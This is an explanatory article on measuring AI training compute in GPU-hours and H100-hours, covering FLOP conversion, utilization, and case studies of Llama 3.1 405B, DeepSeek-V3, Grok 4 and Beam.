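# GPU-hours and H100-hours: measuring AI training compute as accelerator time

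## What a GPU-hour is and how it is converted into operations

A GPU-hour is one graphics processing unit (GPU) in use for one hour. Developers train most large AI models on GPUs. A training run can occupy thousands of them for weeks, and its total in GPU-hours is the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours each is in use. "Chip-hour" and "accelerator-hour" are broader terms that also cover chips other than GPUs, such as Google's TPUs. A GPU-day is 24 GPU-hours, and an H100-hour is one hour on one Nvidia H100 GPU.

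GPU-hours are easy to read from a cluster's logs, but researchers and regulators mostly want to know training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Converting GPU-hours into operations requires knowing which chip was used, which number format it used, and what share of its top speed it reached. Estimators usually have to guess that share.

### What the hours measure

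*Pythia* (2023), a paper on a suite of language models, calculates GPU-hours by multiplying the seconds per training step by the number of steps and the number of GPUs, then dividing by 3,600. Training the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), took 72,300 GPU-hours, or just under twelve days on 256 of Nvidia's A100 chips.

A total in GPU-hours does not depend on how much arithmetic the chips did. A GPU that waits for data all hour adds one GPU-hour, and so does one that multiplies matrices without pause. The age of the chip doesn't affect the total either, although twenty GPU-days now amount to far more operations than they did ten years earlier. Jaime Sevilla and co-authors call this the "obvious downside" of the unit in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a 2022 guide from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks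 trends in AI. They compare the unit to "travel-days", which give a distance only if one knows whether the traveler walked or drove.

The GPU-hour is ambiguous even as a measure of time. *Towards Green Automated Machine Learning* (2021) distinguishes wall-clock time, which includes memory access and other waiting, from the time a chip spends computing, but authors use "GPU time" for both. Adding up the durations of runs that overlap on one chip also overcounts GPU-hours. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026), the durations of ten small training runs total 105 hours, but the runs overlapped and all took place within 11.19 hours. If they shared one GPU throughout, they used about 11 GPU-hours.

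A reported total may include more than the training run that produced the final model. Training one Pythia model of each size took 136,070 GPU-hours, but the team trained two versions of every model and then had to retrain both sets, so the paper used 544,280 GPU-hours, four times as many. The 17,506 accelerator-hours in *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) include 1,283 in crashed runs and 445 in failed ones. Such totals measure the compute used by a whole project. To estimate one model's training compute, Epoch AI recommends counting the final model's training and leaving out trial versions.

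Many papers give no usable total. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) manually audited 240 language-technology papers that name their GPUs and found that only 92 gave any indication of how much the GPUs were used.

### Operations, number formats and peak speed

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of the kind of numbers that neural networks use. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The two are easy to confuse because writers use "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" for either. The number of operations equals the rate multiplied by time, just as distance equals speed multiplied by time. Chips usually multiply two numbers and add the result to a third in one instruction. Chipmakers count this as two FLOP, but some measuring software counts it as one, which easily leads to errors by a factor of two.

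A number format sets how many bits store each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP8 uses 8. Shorter formats are less precise but faster, so a chip's top speed depends on the format. Epoch AI notes that developers have moved toward shorter formats over time. The figures below are peak throughputs, the highest rates the maker specifies, in trillions of FLOP per second (TFLOP/s). The A100 figures come from Epoch AI's hardware database, and the H100 figures come from NVIDIA and *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026).

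| Number format | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, general-purpose cores | 19 | 67 |
| TF32, tensor cores | 160 | 494.5 |
| FP16 or BF16, tensor cores | 310 | 989 |
| FP8, tensor cores | none | 1,978 |

Tensor cores are circuits that only perform matrix multiplication, which makes up nearly all of the arithmetic in training. The A100's peak throughput is 16 times higher in BF16 on the tensor cores than in FP32 on the general-purpose cores, so guessing the wrong number format can cause a larger error than any other step in the conversion.

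Pedersen and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, derive the H100's peak of 989 TFLOP/s by multiplying 132 processor blocks by 4,096 FP16 operations per block per clock cycle and 1.83 billion cycles per second. Nvidia's product page lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for the same format, with an asterisk. This higher figure assumes structured sparsity, in which two of every four values are zero and the chip skips them. The page *peak FLOPS* on Glenn K. Lockwood's website explains that the chip does no extra arithmetic in this mode, so the doubling is nominal. Ordinary training is dense, with no values to skip, so using the higher figure doubles the estimate of operations. The mistake is hard to spot afterwards because 1,979 TFLOP/s is also, to within rounding, the chip's dense peak for FP8.

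### From chip-time to FLOP

Epoch AI maintains a database of AI models with an estimate of training compute for each. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the database's current documentation, sets out how to make such an estimate from hardware and time:

FLOP = number of chips × time in seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilization

The work lies in filling in the terms. Chip-time comes first: 128 TPUs for two days make 256 chip-days. Next comes the type of chip. If the developer does not name it, the estimator infers it from the institution and the year, on the reasoning, for example, that Google would have used the TPUs of the day. The number format follows, and here too there are rules of thumb. Before 2019 it was typically FP32; for a large model from a big company after that, the 2022 guide assumes a 16-bit format. Chip and format together fix the peak, which the estimator looks up. Utilization, the last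 term, is the fraction of the peak that the run achieved. (The European Commission uses a version of this formula for its legal thresholds.)

Epoch's worked example is Image GPT, a model OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI's blog post put the training of the largest version at roughly 2,500 days on Nvidia's V100 chip and gave no number format. Epoch assumed FP16, for which the V100's peak is 125 TFLOP/s, and a utilization of 30%:

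2,500 days × 86,400 s/day × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

OpenAI supplied the first term and the name of the chip, and Epoch assumed the format and the utilization. Epoch chose the low end of its usual 30–40% range for utilization because a network needs particular dimensions to use the V100's tensor cores fully.

An H100 running at its dense BF16 peak of 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s for an hour, or 3,600 seconds, would perform about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. No training run achieves that much, and at 40% utilization an H100-hour yields about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that rate, Image GPT's 60,000 V100-hours of work would take about 5,700 H100-hours. Because chips differ so much, analysts often convert a mixed stock of them into H100-equivalents.

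Epoch counts each operation as one FLOP regardless of its numerical precision. A developer who switches from BF16 to FP8 on the same H100s can therefore get up to twice as many counted FLOP from each GPU-hour.

### Utilization

The rate that belongs in the formula is model FLOP utilization, or MFU. Its numerator is the arithmetic that the model needs. For each token (a word or piece of a word) training makes a forward pass, in which the network computes a prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter. As *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines it, written here for a run on many chips:

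MFU = (tokens per second × operations needed per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s)

Several things keep utilization below 100%. Chips often finish their arithmetic before memory delivers the next numbers, and processors have gained speed faster than memory has. Large models also do not fit on one chip, so chips must exchange results over a network, which is slower than memory. Developers commonly split a model's layers into stages on different GPUs, and the later stages sit idle until the earlier ones pass on their results. Engineers call these idle periods "pipeline bubbles".

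Heat and power also limit a chip's speed. Pedersen and colleagues kept an H100 busy with one large matrix multiplication and found that its clock averaged 1,352 MHz, while the rated peak assumes 1,830 MHz. At that clock, a chip that never waited for anything would still reach only about 74% of its rated speed. Simple mistakes can also lower utilization. In one training job on 256 H100s, someone had left a debugging option on, and the chips spent most of each step waiting for its checks. Removing it raised utilization by a factor of 2.5, though an hour on those chips still counted as the same number of GPU-hours.

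MFU differs from the "GPU utilization" on a monitoring screen, which can stay high when memory is the bottleneck and MFU has dropped. Unlike MFU, hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) includes operations that are repeated to save memory. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and these can take up more memory than the chips have, so developers often discard some and compute them again.

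Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) show in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* how far MFU and HFU can diverge. Recomputing all activations requires an extra forward pass and adds 30–40% to the computing time. By recomputing only the parts that save much memory for little arithmetic, and by dividing some of the remaining work among chips, they cut the time per step of a 530-billion-parameter model from 49 seconds to 38. MFU was then 56.0% and HFU 57.0%. The step times imply that full recomputation gave an MFU of about 43% and an HFU of about 58%, so the chips were about as busy but each GPU-hour produced nearly a quarter less training.

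Using HFU in the formula gives the operations the chips executed, which can exceed those the model needed by a third. The label a developer uses does not always match the rate. Pedersen and colleagues, for example, still called a video model's rate MFU after they added recomputation to the count, which raised it from 26% to 33%. Reported rates can also be wrong. One job on 288 GPUs had a reported rate of 54%, but the corrected figure was 18%, because the training software had used widths that were too large for parts of the model.

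MFU is also usually measured while a run is going well. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (Hagemann, Weinbach and colleagues, 2023) timed ten training steps for each set-up and dropped the first as a warm-up. Reported hours, however, may include crashes, restarts and steps that the developer later discarded. Goodput is the share of clock time spent on steps that the developer kept in the final model. If the hours include lost time but the MFU does not, the operation count should also be multiplied by goodput.

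When developers don't report utilization, estimators use a default. In 2022 Epoch AI suggested 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. The figure for language models was lower because they have to be spread over many chips. The evidence at the time included 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3, 39% for Google's GShard, and 43–52% for a team that was deliberately trying to raise utilization. For smaller networks, it included Hobbhahn's measurements of 13 image classifiers on a single GPU, which were mostly 30–75%, though he warned that the software miscounted some operations.

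Epoch's current documentation gives 30–50% as typical for large distributed runs, so the old language-model default is now the bottom of the range. Hagemann and colleagues reached 70.5% with a 13-billion-parameter model, but they measured this over a few training steps while searching for the fastest set-up.

Ordinary jobs have much lower utilization. Pedersen and colleagues found an average MFU of 25% across 608 training jobs on H100s, and the largest job, on 5,888 GPUs, averaged under 14%. These jobs all came from one research group, and most were far smaller than a frontier run. Developers also have more reason to tune an expensive final run than an experiment, so the 30–50% range looks sound for final runs but too high for experiments.

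Epoch's staff assume different utilization rates when they have reason to. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) ran the formula backwards, from FLOP to GPU-hours to dollars, for two Chinese companies. They assumed 15–35% utilization for pre-training because the H800 chip has the H100's peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips. They assumed even lower rates for reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of the time generating answers for scoring: 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The discrepancy between these two ranges suggests that people outside the companies know little about the actual rate.

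### Counting operations instead

There is a way to estimate training compute without any hardware data. In a forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so two FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because it computes two sets of gradients, one for the parameters and one to hand back to the layer before. That makes six:

FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

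The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a small part of the network. In a dense model, every parameter is active. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to Qwen3-8B, a dense model with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, and gets 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It converts this to about 1.26 million H100-hours, assuming the GPUs run at 38% of a rounded peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s.

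Epoch prefers to count operations whenever the details are known, because a developer can state the numbers of parameters and tokens exactly, whereas the hardware-time method usually relies on an assumed utilization. The 2022 guide recommends using both methods as a check. For the few models in the guide where both were possible, the results differed by no more than a factor of 1.7, which is also the ratio between the two ends of the 30–50% utilization range.

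The check is weaker when the developer has reported an MFU, because an MFU is itself calculated from an operation count. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, uses 6 × active parameters per token and excludes recomputation. Multiplying the hours by the peak and by such an MFU mostly returns the original count. Agreement then shows that the developer's hours and tokens are consistent with each other, but it is not a second measurement of the operations. The count can also be wrong, as in the 288-GPU job, where the operations per token were off by a factor of three.

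### How far off an estimate may be

Epoch gives each entry in its database one of three grades. "Confident" means that the true value should lie within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, since June 2024 each range should contain the true value about 90% of the time. For a figure the size of Image GPT's, "Confident" would mean a range of 2.7 × 10²¹ to 2.4 × 10²² FLOP.

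An estimate can still receive the top grade without a reported utilization rate, because the usual range of 30–50% is narrow compared with the factor of 3 that the grade allows. Most of the poor rates above also fall within that margin. For example, an estimator who assumes 40% for a run that reached 14% is off by a factor of 2.9. The error can be larger for reinforcement learning. At the 1–10% utilization in Denain and Wu's appendix, assuming 40% overstates the operations by a factor of 4 to 40.

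An unknown number format can lower an entry's rating to "Likely". Epoch's example is MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on one V100. The chip and training time are certain, but the developers did not report the precision or whether they used the tensor cores, which could change the estimate by a factor of 4. "Speculative" is for models whose chips and training time are themselves guesses. Epoch rates GPT-4 "Speculative" because it had only secondhand reports of how many chips OpenAI used and for how long.

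Each entry has one grade for its parameters, dataset size and compute, and the least certain of the three determines it. A model with well-documented GPU-hours can therefore get a low grade if nobody outside the company knows how much text it was trained on.

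## Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4: what reported hours include

Developers choose what to include when they publish a total in GPU-hours. In 2024 Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek published totals for models whose size and amount of training data were also public, so readers can check the totals against a count of operations. Elon Musk's company xAI published no total for Grok 4 in 2025, so outsiders had to estimate it.

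### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalog page that reprints Meta's figures, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for it. The page also lists 7.0 million for the 70-billion-parameter model and 1.46 million for the 8-billion-parameter model, for a total of 39.3 million. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported the total as the training time of the 405B model alone, which is 27% too high.

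Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), puts pre-training at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token, here on 15.6 trillion tokens of text. The operation count gives the same figure: 6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² = 3.8 × 10²⁵. If the chips had run at their BF16 peak for every reported hour, they would have performed almost three times as much:

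30.84 × 10⁶ h × 3,600 s/h × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s = 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The average utilization over all the hours was therefore about 35%, lower than any MFU reported in the paper. Meta measured 43% on 8,192 GPUs, 41% on 16,384, and 38% on 16,384 with 131,072-token training sequences.

When Llama 3.1 405B trained on 16,384 GPUs, each chip sustained about 400 TFLOP/s. At that rate, the model's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 26.4 million GPU-hours. That leaves 4.4 million of the reported 30.8 million GPU-hours, about a seventh, unaccounted for.

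Lost time probably explains most of it. During 54 days of pre-training, Meta counted 466 interruptions, of which 419 were unexpected and mostly due to hardware. The GPUs work in lockstep, so a single failure can force the whole job to restart from its last saved state. Meta reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time, a measure of goodput. If the full 10% were lost, the 26.4 million hours would rise to 29.3 million, and each interruption would have lost 17 minutes on average, or about 4,600 GPU-hours across 16,384 chips.

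After the main stage, Meta trained the model on roughly 800 billion more tokens in increasingly long sequences, to extend its context window (the amount of text it can handle at once) from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. The usual formula gives 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for this stage. At the lower rate for long sequences, and with the same 10% loss, that adds 1.6 million GPU-hours and brings the sum to 30.9 million, almost exactly the published total.

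This close fit is partly luck. The formula leaves out attention, the part of the network that compares each token with earlier ones, which takes more compute per token as sequences get longer. NVIDIA puts one 8,192-token training sequence for this model at 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, 9% more than the formula gives. If Meta's rates include attention, the pieces add up to more than the published total, and the share of lost time must have been well under 10%. Meta also put the model through six rounds of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In each round, the latest model typically generated 10 to 30 candidate answers to every prompt, and a second model selected the best. Meta's table does not divide the hours by phase, so outsiders can't tell how many went to post-training.

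None of this matters much for estimating compute. Using only the reported hours and an assumed 40% utilization gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 16% above the operation count. Reconstructing the hours from other details in the paper is riskier. For example, multiplying 16,384 GPUs by 54 days gives only 21.2 million GPU-hours, because the 54 days were a sample period covering part of the training run. The full total would take 78 days at that cluster size.

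### DeepSeek-V3: the hours and the cost

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It trained the model on Nvidia's H800, the variant of the H100 with slower links. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides the hours by phase:

| Phase | H800-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
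| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The dollar figures are the hours multiplied by an assumed rental price. They are not what DeepSeek paid for its chips, and they exclude salaries.

DeepSeek states that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one component to see what difference it makes. The total also excludes the training of a reasoning model in the DeepSeek-R1 series, whose output DeepSeek-V3 learned from in post-training. Learning from that output helps explain why post-training took only 5,000 GPU-hours, which would occupy the 2,048-GPU cluster for less than two and a half hours.

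The excluded work may have cost several times as much as the run. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took 9.6% of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share fell in the same range, $5.576 million for the final run would imply $25–58 million in total. This estimate is rough because each company's share covers about a year of work and several models. The shares also measure spending, and final runs probably made up a larger share of operations because experiments run at lower utilization.

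DeepSeek's pre-training hours may not include lost time, whereas Meta's do. DeepSeek reports 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2,664,000. DeepSeek apparently multiplied a rounded rate by the number of tokens instead of adding up the time on the cluster. The difference is probably small. DeepSeek says it never had to return to an earlier saved state because training had gone wrong. Hardware failures could still have caused delays, but DeepSeek also says that pre-training took less than two months. On 2,048 GPUs, 2.664 million GPU-hours is 54 days, so at most about a week could have been lost.

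### DeepSeek-V3: the number format

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The operation count for pre-training is:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A common mistake is to estimate DeepSeek-V3's training compute using all 671 billion parameters. The reported hours rule out the result, 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because it is six times what the chips could have performed in that time at their BF16 peak.

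Converting the hours to operations is harder because it is unclear which peak to use. DeepSeek trained the model in "FP8 mixed precision", using FP8 for part of the arithmetic and longer formats for the rest. Denain and Wu use an FP8 peak of 1,513 TFLOP/s for the H800. That figure probably belongs to a slower version of the chip, because it is only 1.5 times the BF16 peak, while the H100's FP8 peak is twice its BF16 peak. The table applies each peak to the 2.664 million pre-training hours.

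| Assumed peak | TFLOP/s | Utilization implied by the operation count | FLOP if one assumes 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 989 | 35% | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| FP8, Denain and Wu's figure | 1,513 | 23% | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| FP8, the H100's figure | 1,979 | 17% | 7.6 × 10²⁴ |

Epoch AI's rule is to use the 16-bit peak only if the developer doesn't state a number format. DeepSeek stated FP8, so the estimate uses the H100's FP8 peak. At 40% utilization, this gives 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 2.3 times the operation count. If DeepSeek had not stated the format, the estimate would have been 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only 15% too high. Knowing the format therefore makes the estimate less accurate unless the estimator also lowers the assumed utilization.

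Utilization falls in FP8 because the shorter format speeds up the arithmetic more than everything else. Suppose a training step takes ten seconds in BF16, with five seconds of arithmetic at full speed and five of waiting for memory and the network, so utilization is 50%. If FP8 halves the arithmetic time and the waiting stays the same, the step takes 7.5 seconds, of which 2.5 are arithmetic, and utilization drops to 33%. The run is now a third faster, but an estimator who still assumed 50% utilization would conclude that its speed had doubled. In practice, FP8 also shrinks some of the data the chips move, so the waiting falls somewhat too.

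Few measurements exist to correct for this. When Epoch AI studied why training compute was growing, it had utilization estimates for only 22 models.

Dividing the operation counts by the hours gives 1.23 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour for both DeepSeek-V3's pre-training and Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek's rate was no higher than Meta's, even though DeepSeek used a faster number format and Meta's hours include restarts and later training. Two likely reasons are the H800's slower links and DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design, which has to send tokens back and forth between the chips that hold different parts of the model. For this pair of models, the ratio of the hours is a better guide to the ratio of the operations than anything based on FP8 peaks. Meta reported 11 times as many hours, and its model took about 11.5 times as many operations.

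### Grok 4: estimating hours from outside

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. At the launch it had published neither a model card nor a description of how it built the model, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That rules out an operation count as well as a conversion from reported hours.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, eight times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. It based this estimate on what was known about the earlier Grok 3 and on assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. The Grok 3 figures are also estimates. Epoch AI puts that model's training compute at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on its training time, the hardware xAI had available, and statements by xAI and Musk.

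The reported size of the increase depends on how one reads xAI's remarks at the launch. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that Grok 4 used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as Grok 3. The DeepLearning.AI article describes a more than tenfold increase in training overall. A chip-time calculation favors Palazzolo's reading. Ten times Grok 3's total would be 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would keep 200,000 H100s busy for 22 months at 40% of their BF16 peak, but Grok 4 came out less than five months after Grok 3. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only slightly above its figure for Grok 3, and calls it the largest known training run, though larger ones may well have followed.

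Epoch's two figures for Grok 4, 246 million H100-hours and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, are hard to reconcile. At the BF16 peak, those hours would yield 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the FLOP figure implies 57% utilization. That is above Epoch's usual range of 30–50%, and reinforcement learning normally lowers the average. Against the FP8 peak, utilization would be 29%, which is more plausible. Either xAI did much of the training in FP8, or one of the two estimates is substantially wrong.

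Epoch also derives the electricity use and cost from the hours. It estimates 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity by multiplying the hours by the H100's maximum draw of 700 watts, by 2.03 for other hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and losses, and by about three quarters because chips rarely draw their maximum. It calculates the cost once from rental prices of $1.90–2.20 per H100-hour and once from the depreciation of purchased chips plus electricity. Both methods give $490 million, which supports the price per hour but not the number of hours, since both use the same estimate of hours. Epoch warns of "significant uncertainty" about the hours and the FLOP because xAI's public statements are often vague, and it gives no range for either.

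Even less information is available for other closed models. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch derived a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The range is wide because Epoch had to guess the price of a GPU-hour as well as the utilization. When the cost is also unknown, Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores, since models with more training compute tend to score higher. In a test on models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Llama 3.1 405B, this method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a third too low, while an estimate from the reported hours and a standard 40% utilization comes within 16%.

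### How often developers disclose their hardware

No survey has counted how many developers publish GPU-hours, but a recent study counted how many reveal their chips. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) examined about 4,000 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, as of early May 2026. They searched each model's card, code repository and any linked paper for signs of the training hardware, and found none for more than 40% of the models. They found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 of 3,876 models.

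The test was lenient because a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, could count as a sign, even though it doesn't show which type of chip the developer used, how many, or for how long. The share of developers who report a total in hours must therefore be well below the nearly 60% whose models passed. The sample also consists of popular models, many of them small, rather than the largest training runs.

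Disclosure is no better for closed models. Ríos and colleagues note that Epoch's database lists training hardware for only 38% of the notable ones, and they expect that developers reported it directly for even fewer. OpenAI and Anthropic are known to use chips from several makers, but neither says which chips trained which model. In mid-2025, Epoch listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and it rated only nine of its compute estimates for them as high-precision.

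Some developers still publish hours, as Reflection did for its 2026 model Beam. DeepSeek published an unusually detailed table in 2024 but has since stopped reporting hours. The main text of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the architecture, training schedule and software at length, but it doesn't give the GPU-hours, number of chips or cost, or name the chip used for training. Ríos and colleagues cite reports that DeepSeek used a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips. If so, a total in hours would mean little without a breakdown by chip.

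The operation count can still be calculated, because DeepSeek published the parameter and token counts. The larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the figure for DeepSeek-V3. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, which gives 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

These counts cover only pre-training and miss a good deal of the work DeepSeek-V4 needed. When the model's error suddenly jumped during pre-training, the software returned to a slightly earlier point and ran for a while in a more stable mode, in which each step took about 20% longer. In post-training, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then used more than ten of them to teach the final model. A total in GPU-hours could have included all of this work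 or none of it, depending on what DeepSeek chose to count.

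## Beam: comparing hours across chip generations

The hours for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 are easy to compare because the H100 and the H800 have the same peak speed. Beam, a model that the American company Reflection released in 2026, is harder to compare because it was trained on Nvidia's GB300, a newer chip with more than twice the H100's BF16 peak. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the number of chips, the duration, the utilization and the time lost to failures, so readers can work out how the hours were spent.

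### Where Beam's pre-training hours went

Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token. Reflection pre-trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, using 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, or 3.23 million GPU-hours. The operation count is:

6 × 23.4 × 10⁹ × 23.8 × 10¹² = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Reflection did most of the arithmetic in BF16, for which it puts the chip's dense peak at 2,250 TFLOP/s. At that speed, the chips could have performed almost eight times as many operations:

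3.23 × 10⁶ h × 3,600 s/h × 2,250 × 10¹² FLOP/s = 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The run therefore used about 13% of its peak capacity. Someone who knew only the hours and assumed the usual 30–50% utilization would estimate 7.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 2.3 to 3.9 times the operation count. The top of that range is off by more than the factor of 3 that Epoch AI allows for its "Confident" grade.

Several losses produce the 13%. MFU was 21% when the run was going well, but the chips took a while to regain full speed after each restart, which lowered the average over all executed steps to 18%. Goodput was 77.0%, so nearly a quarter of the clock time produced nothing that Reflection kept. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives 13.9%, slightly more than the 12.8% that the operation count implies, probably because the cluster did other work for 1.7 of the 21.9 days. Reflection lists the 77% next to the full 21.9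 days, but the figures agree if it applies to the other 20.2. Leaving out the 1.7 days would reduce the total to 2.98 million GPU-hours.

The job had to recover 103 times, about once every five hours. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes, with 5.5 spent detecting the failure, shutting the job down and rescheduling it, and 4.2 spent starting training again. At that pace, 103 recoveries would take only 17 hours. The rest of the lost time, at least two and a half days, probably went to unusually long recoveries and to repeating steps that the job had not yet saved.

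After a recovery, the chips took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of their normal utilization. In 19 cases the job crashed again before it regained full speed. Reflection counts this slow period against MFU, so goodput alone understates the compute lost to a restart.

On average, Beam lost 47 to 65 minutes per recovery, depending on how one treats the 1.7 days of other work, compared with at most 17 minutes per interruption for Llama 3.1 405B.

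Reflection fixed much of this by relaunching the job for the last fifth of the steps with better hardware checks and a different schedule for saving progress, and goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. The report's introduction gives only the later figure, along with the 21% MFU. Applying those two percentages to all 3.23 million hours gives 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still 1.5 times too high.

The total also leaves out Reflection's spare chips. Reflection used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the other eight in reserve, running less urgent jobs on them. Counting the spares would add 12.5% to the hours.

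After pre-training, Reflection trained Beam on longer sequences, and MFU fell to 13.7% at 32,000 tokens and 7.7% at 512,000. Part of this drop occurs because Reflection leaves attention out of its operation count. Attention made up only about 2% of the arithmetic in pre-training but takes a larger share as sequences get longer.

### Beam and DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took almost the same number of operations as Beam's, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Beam used 21% more GPU-hours (3.23 million against 2.66 million), even though its chip has more than twice the peak speed of DeepSeek-V3's.

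One reason is that Beam's total includes lost time, whereas DeepSeek-V3's apparently doesn't. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper from DeepSeek, supports this by reporting a normal training speed of 272.8 billion tokens per day on 2,048 GPUs. At that speed, the run would take 2.67 million GPU-hours, within 0.1% of the published total. With 21% MFU and no lost time, Beam would take 1.96 million GPU-hours, about a quarter fewer than DeepSeek-V3.

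That still makes the GB300 only 1.4 times as fast as the H800, although its BF16 peak is 2.3 times as high. The number format explains some of the gap. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplications in the faster FP8 format, whereas Reflection mostly used BF16. DeepSeek also designed its training schedule to overlap nearly all communication between chips with arithmetic. Reflection also overlapped the two, and cut the time per step by 10% by replacing a routine that had been delaying communication.

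The reason Beam's utilization was only 21% is less clear. The two models differ in design, software and hardware, so the comparison doesn't show that the GB300 is harder to use well.

The companies' MFU figures are not directly comparable either. DeepSeek reports both 43.7% and 38.9% for the same run, measured against the BF16 peak. The higher figure counts attention between all pairs of tokens in a sequence, while the lower one counts only attention to earlier tokens, which is all the model needs. Reflection's method leaves out attention and gives 35% for DeepSeek-V3.

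### Converting to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI states computing power in H100-equivalents instead of operations per second because a familiar chip is easier to picture. The unit also shows growth that a count of chips would miss. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster. The roughly 800,000 chips had the computing power of 2 million H100s.

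Epoch AI's current definition, in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), divides a chip's dense 8-bit peak by the H100's. For chips without an 8-bit mode, Epoch uses the 16-bit peak. The earlier *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) measured performance at 16-bit precision. The table compares the two approaches, with dense peaks in TFLOP/s.

| Chip | 16-bit peak | 8-bit peak | H100-equivalents (16-bit) | H100-equivalents (Epoch's 8-bit rule) |
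|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | none | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| A100 | 310 | 620 (integers only) | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| H20 | 148 | 296 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| H800 | 989 | 1,979 | 1 | 1 |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 1 | 1 |
| B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

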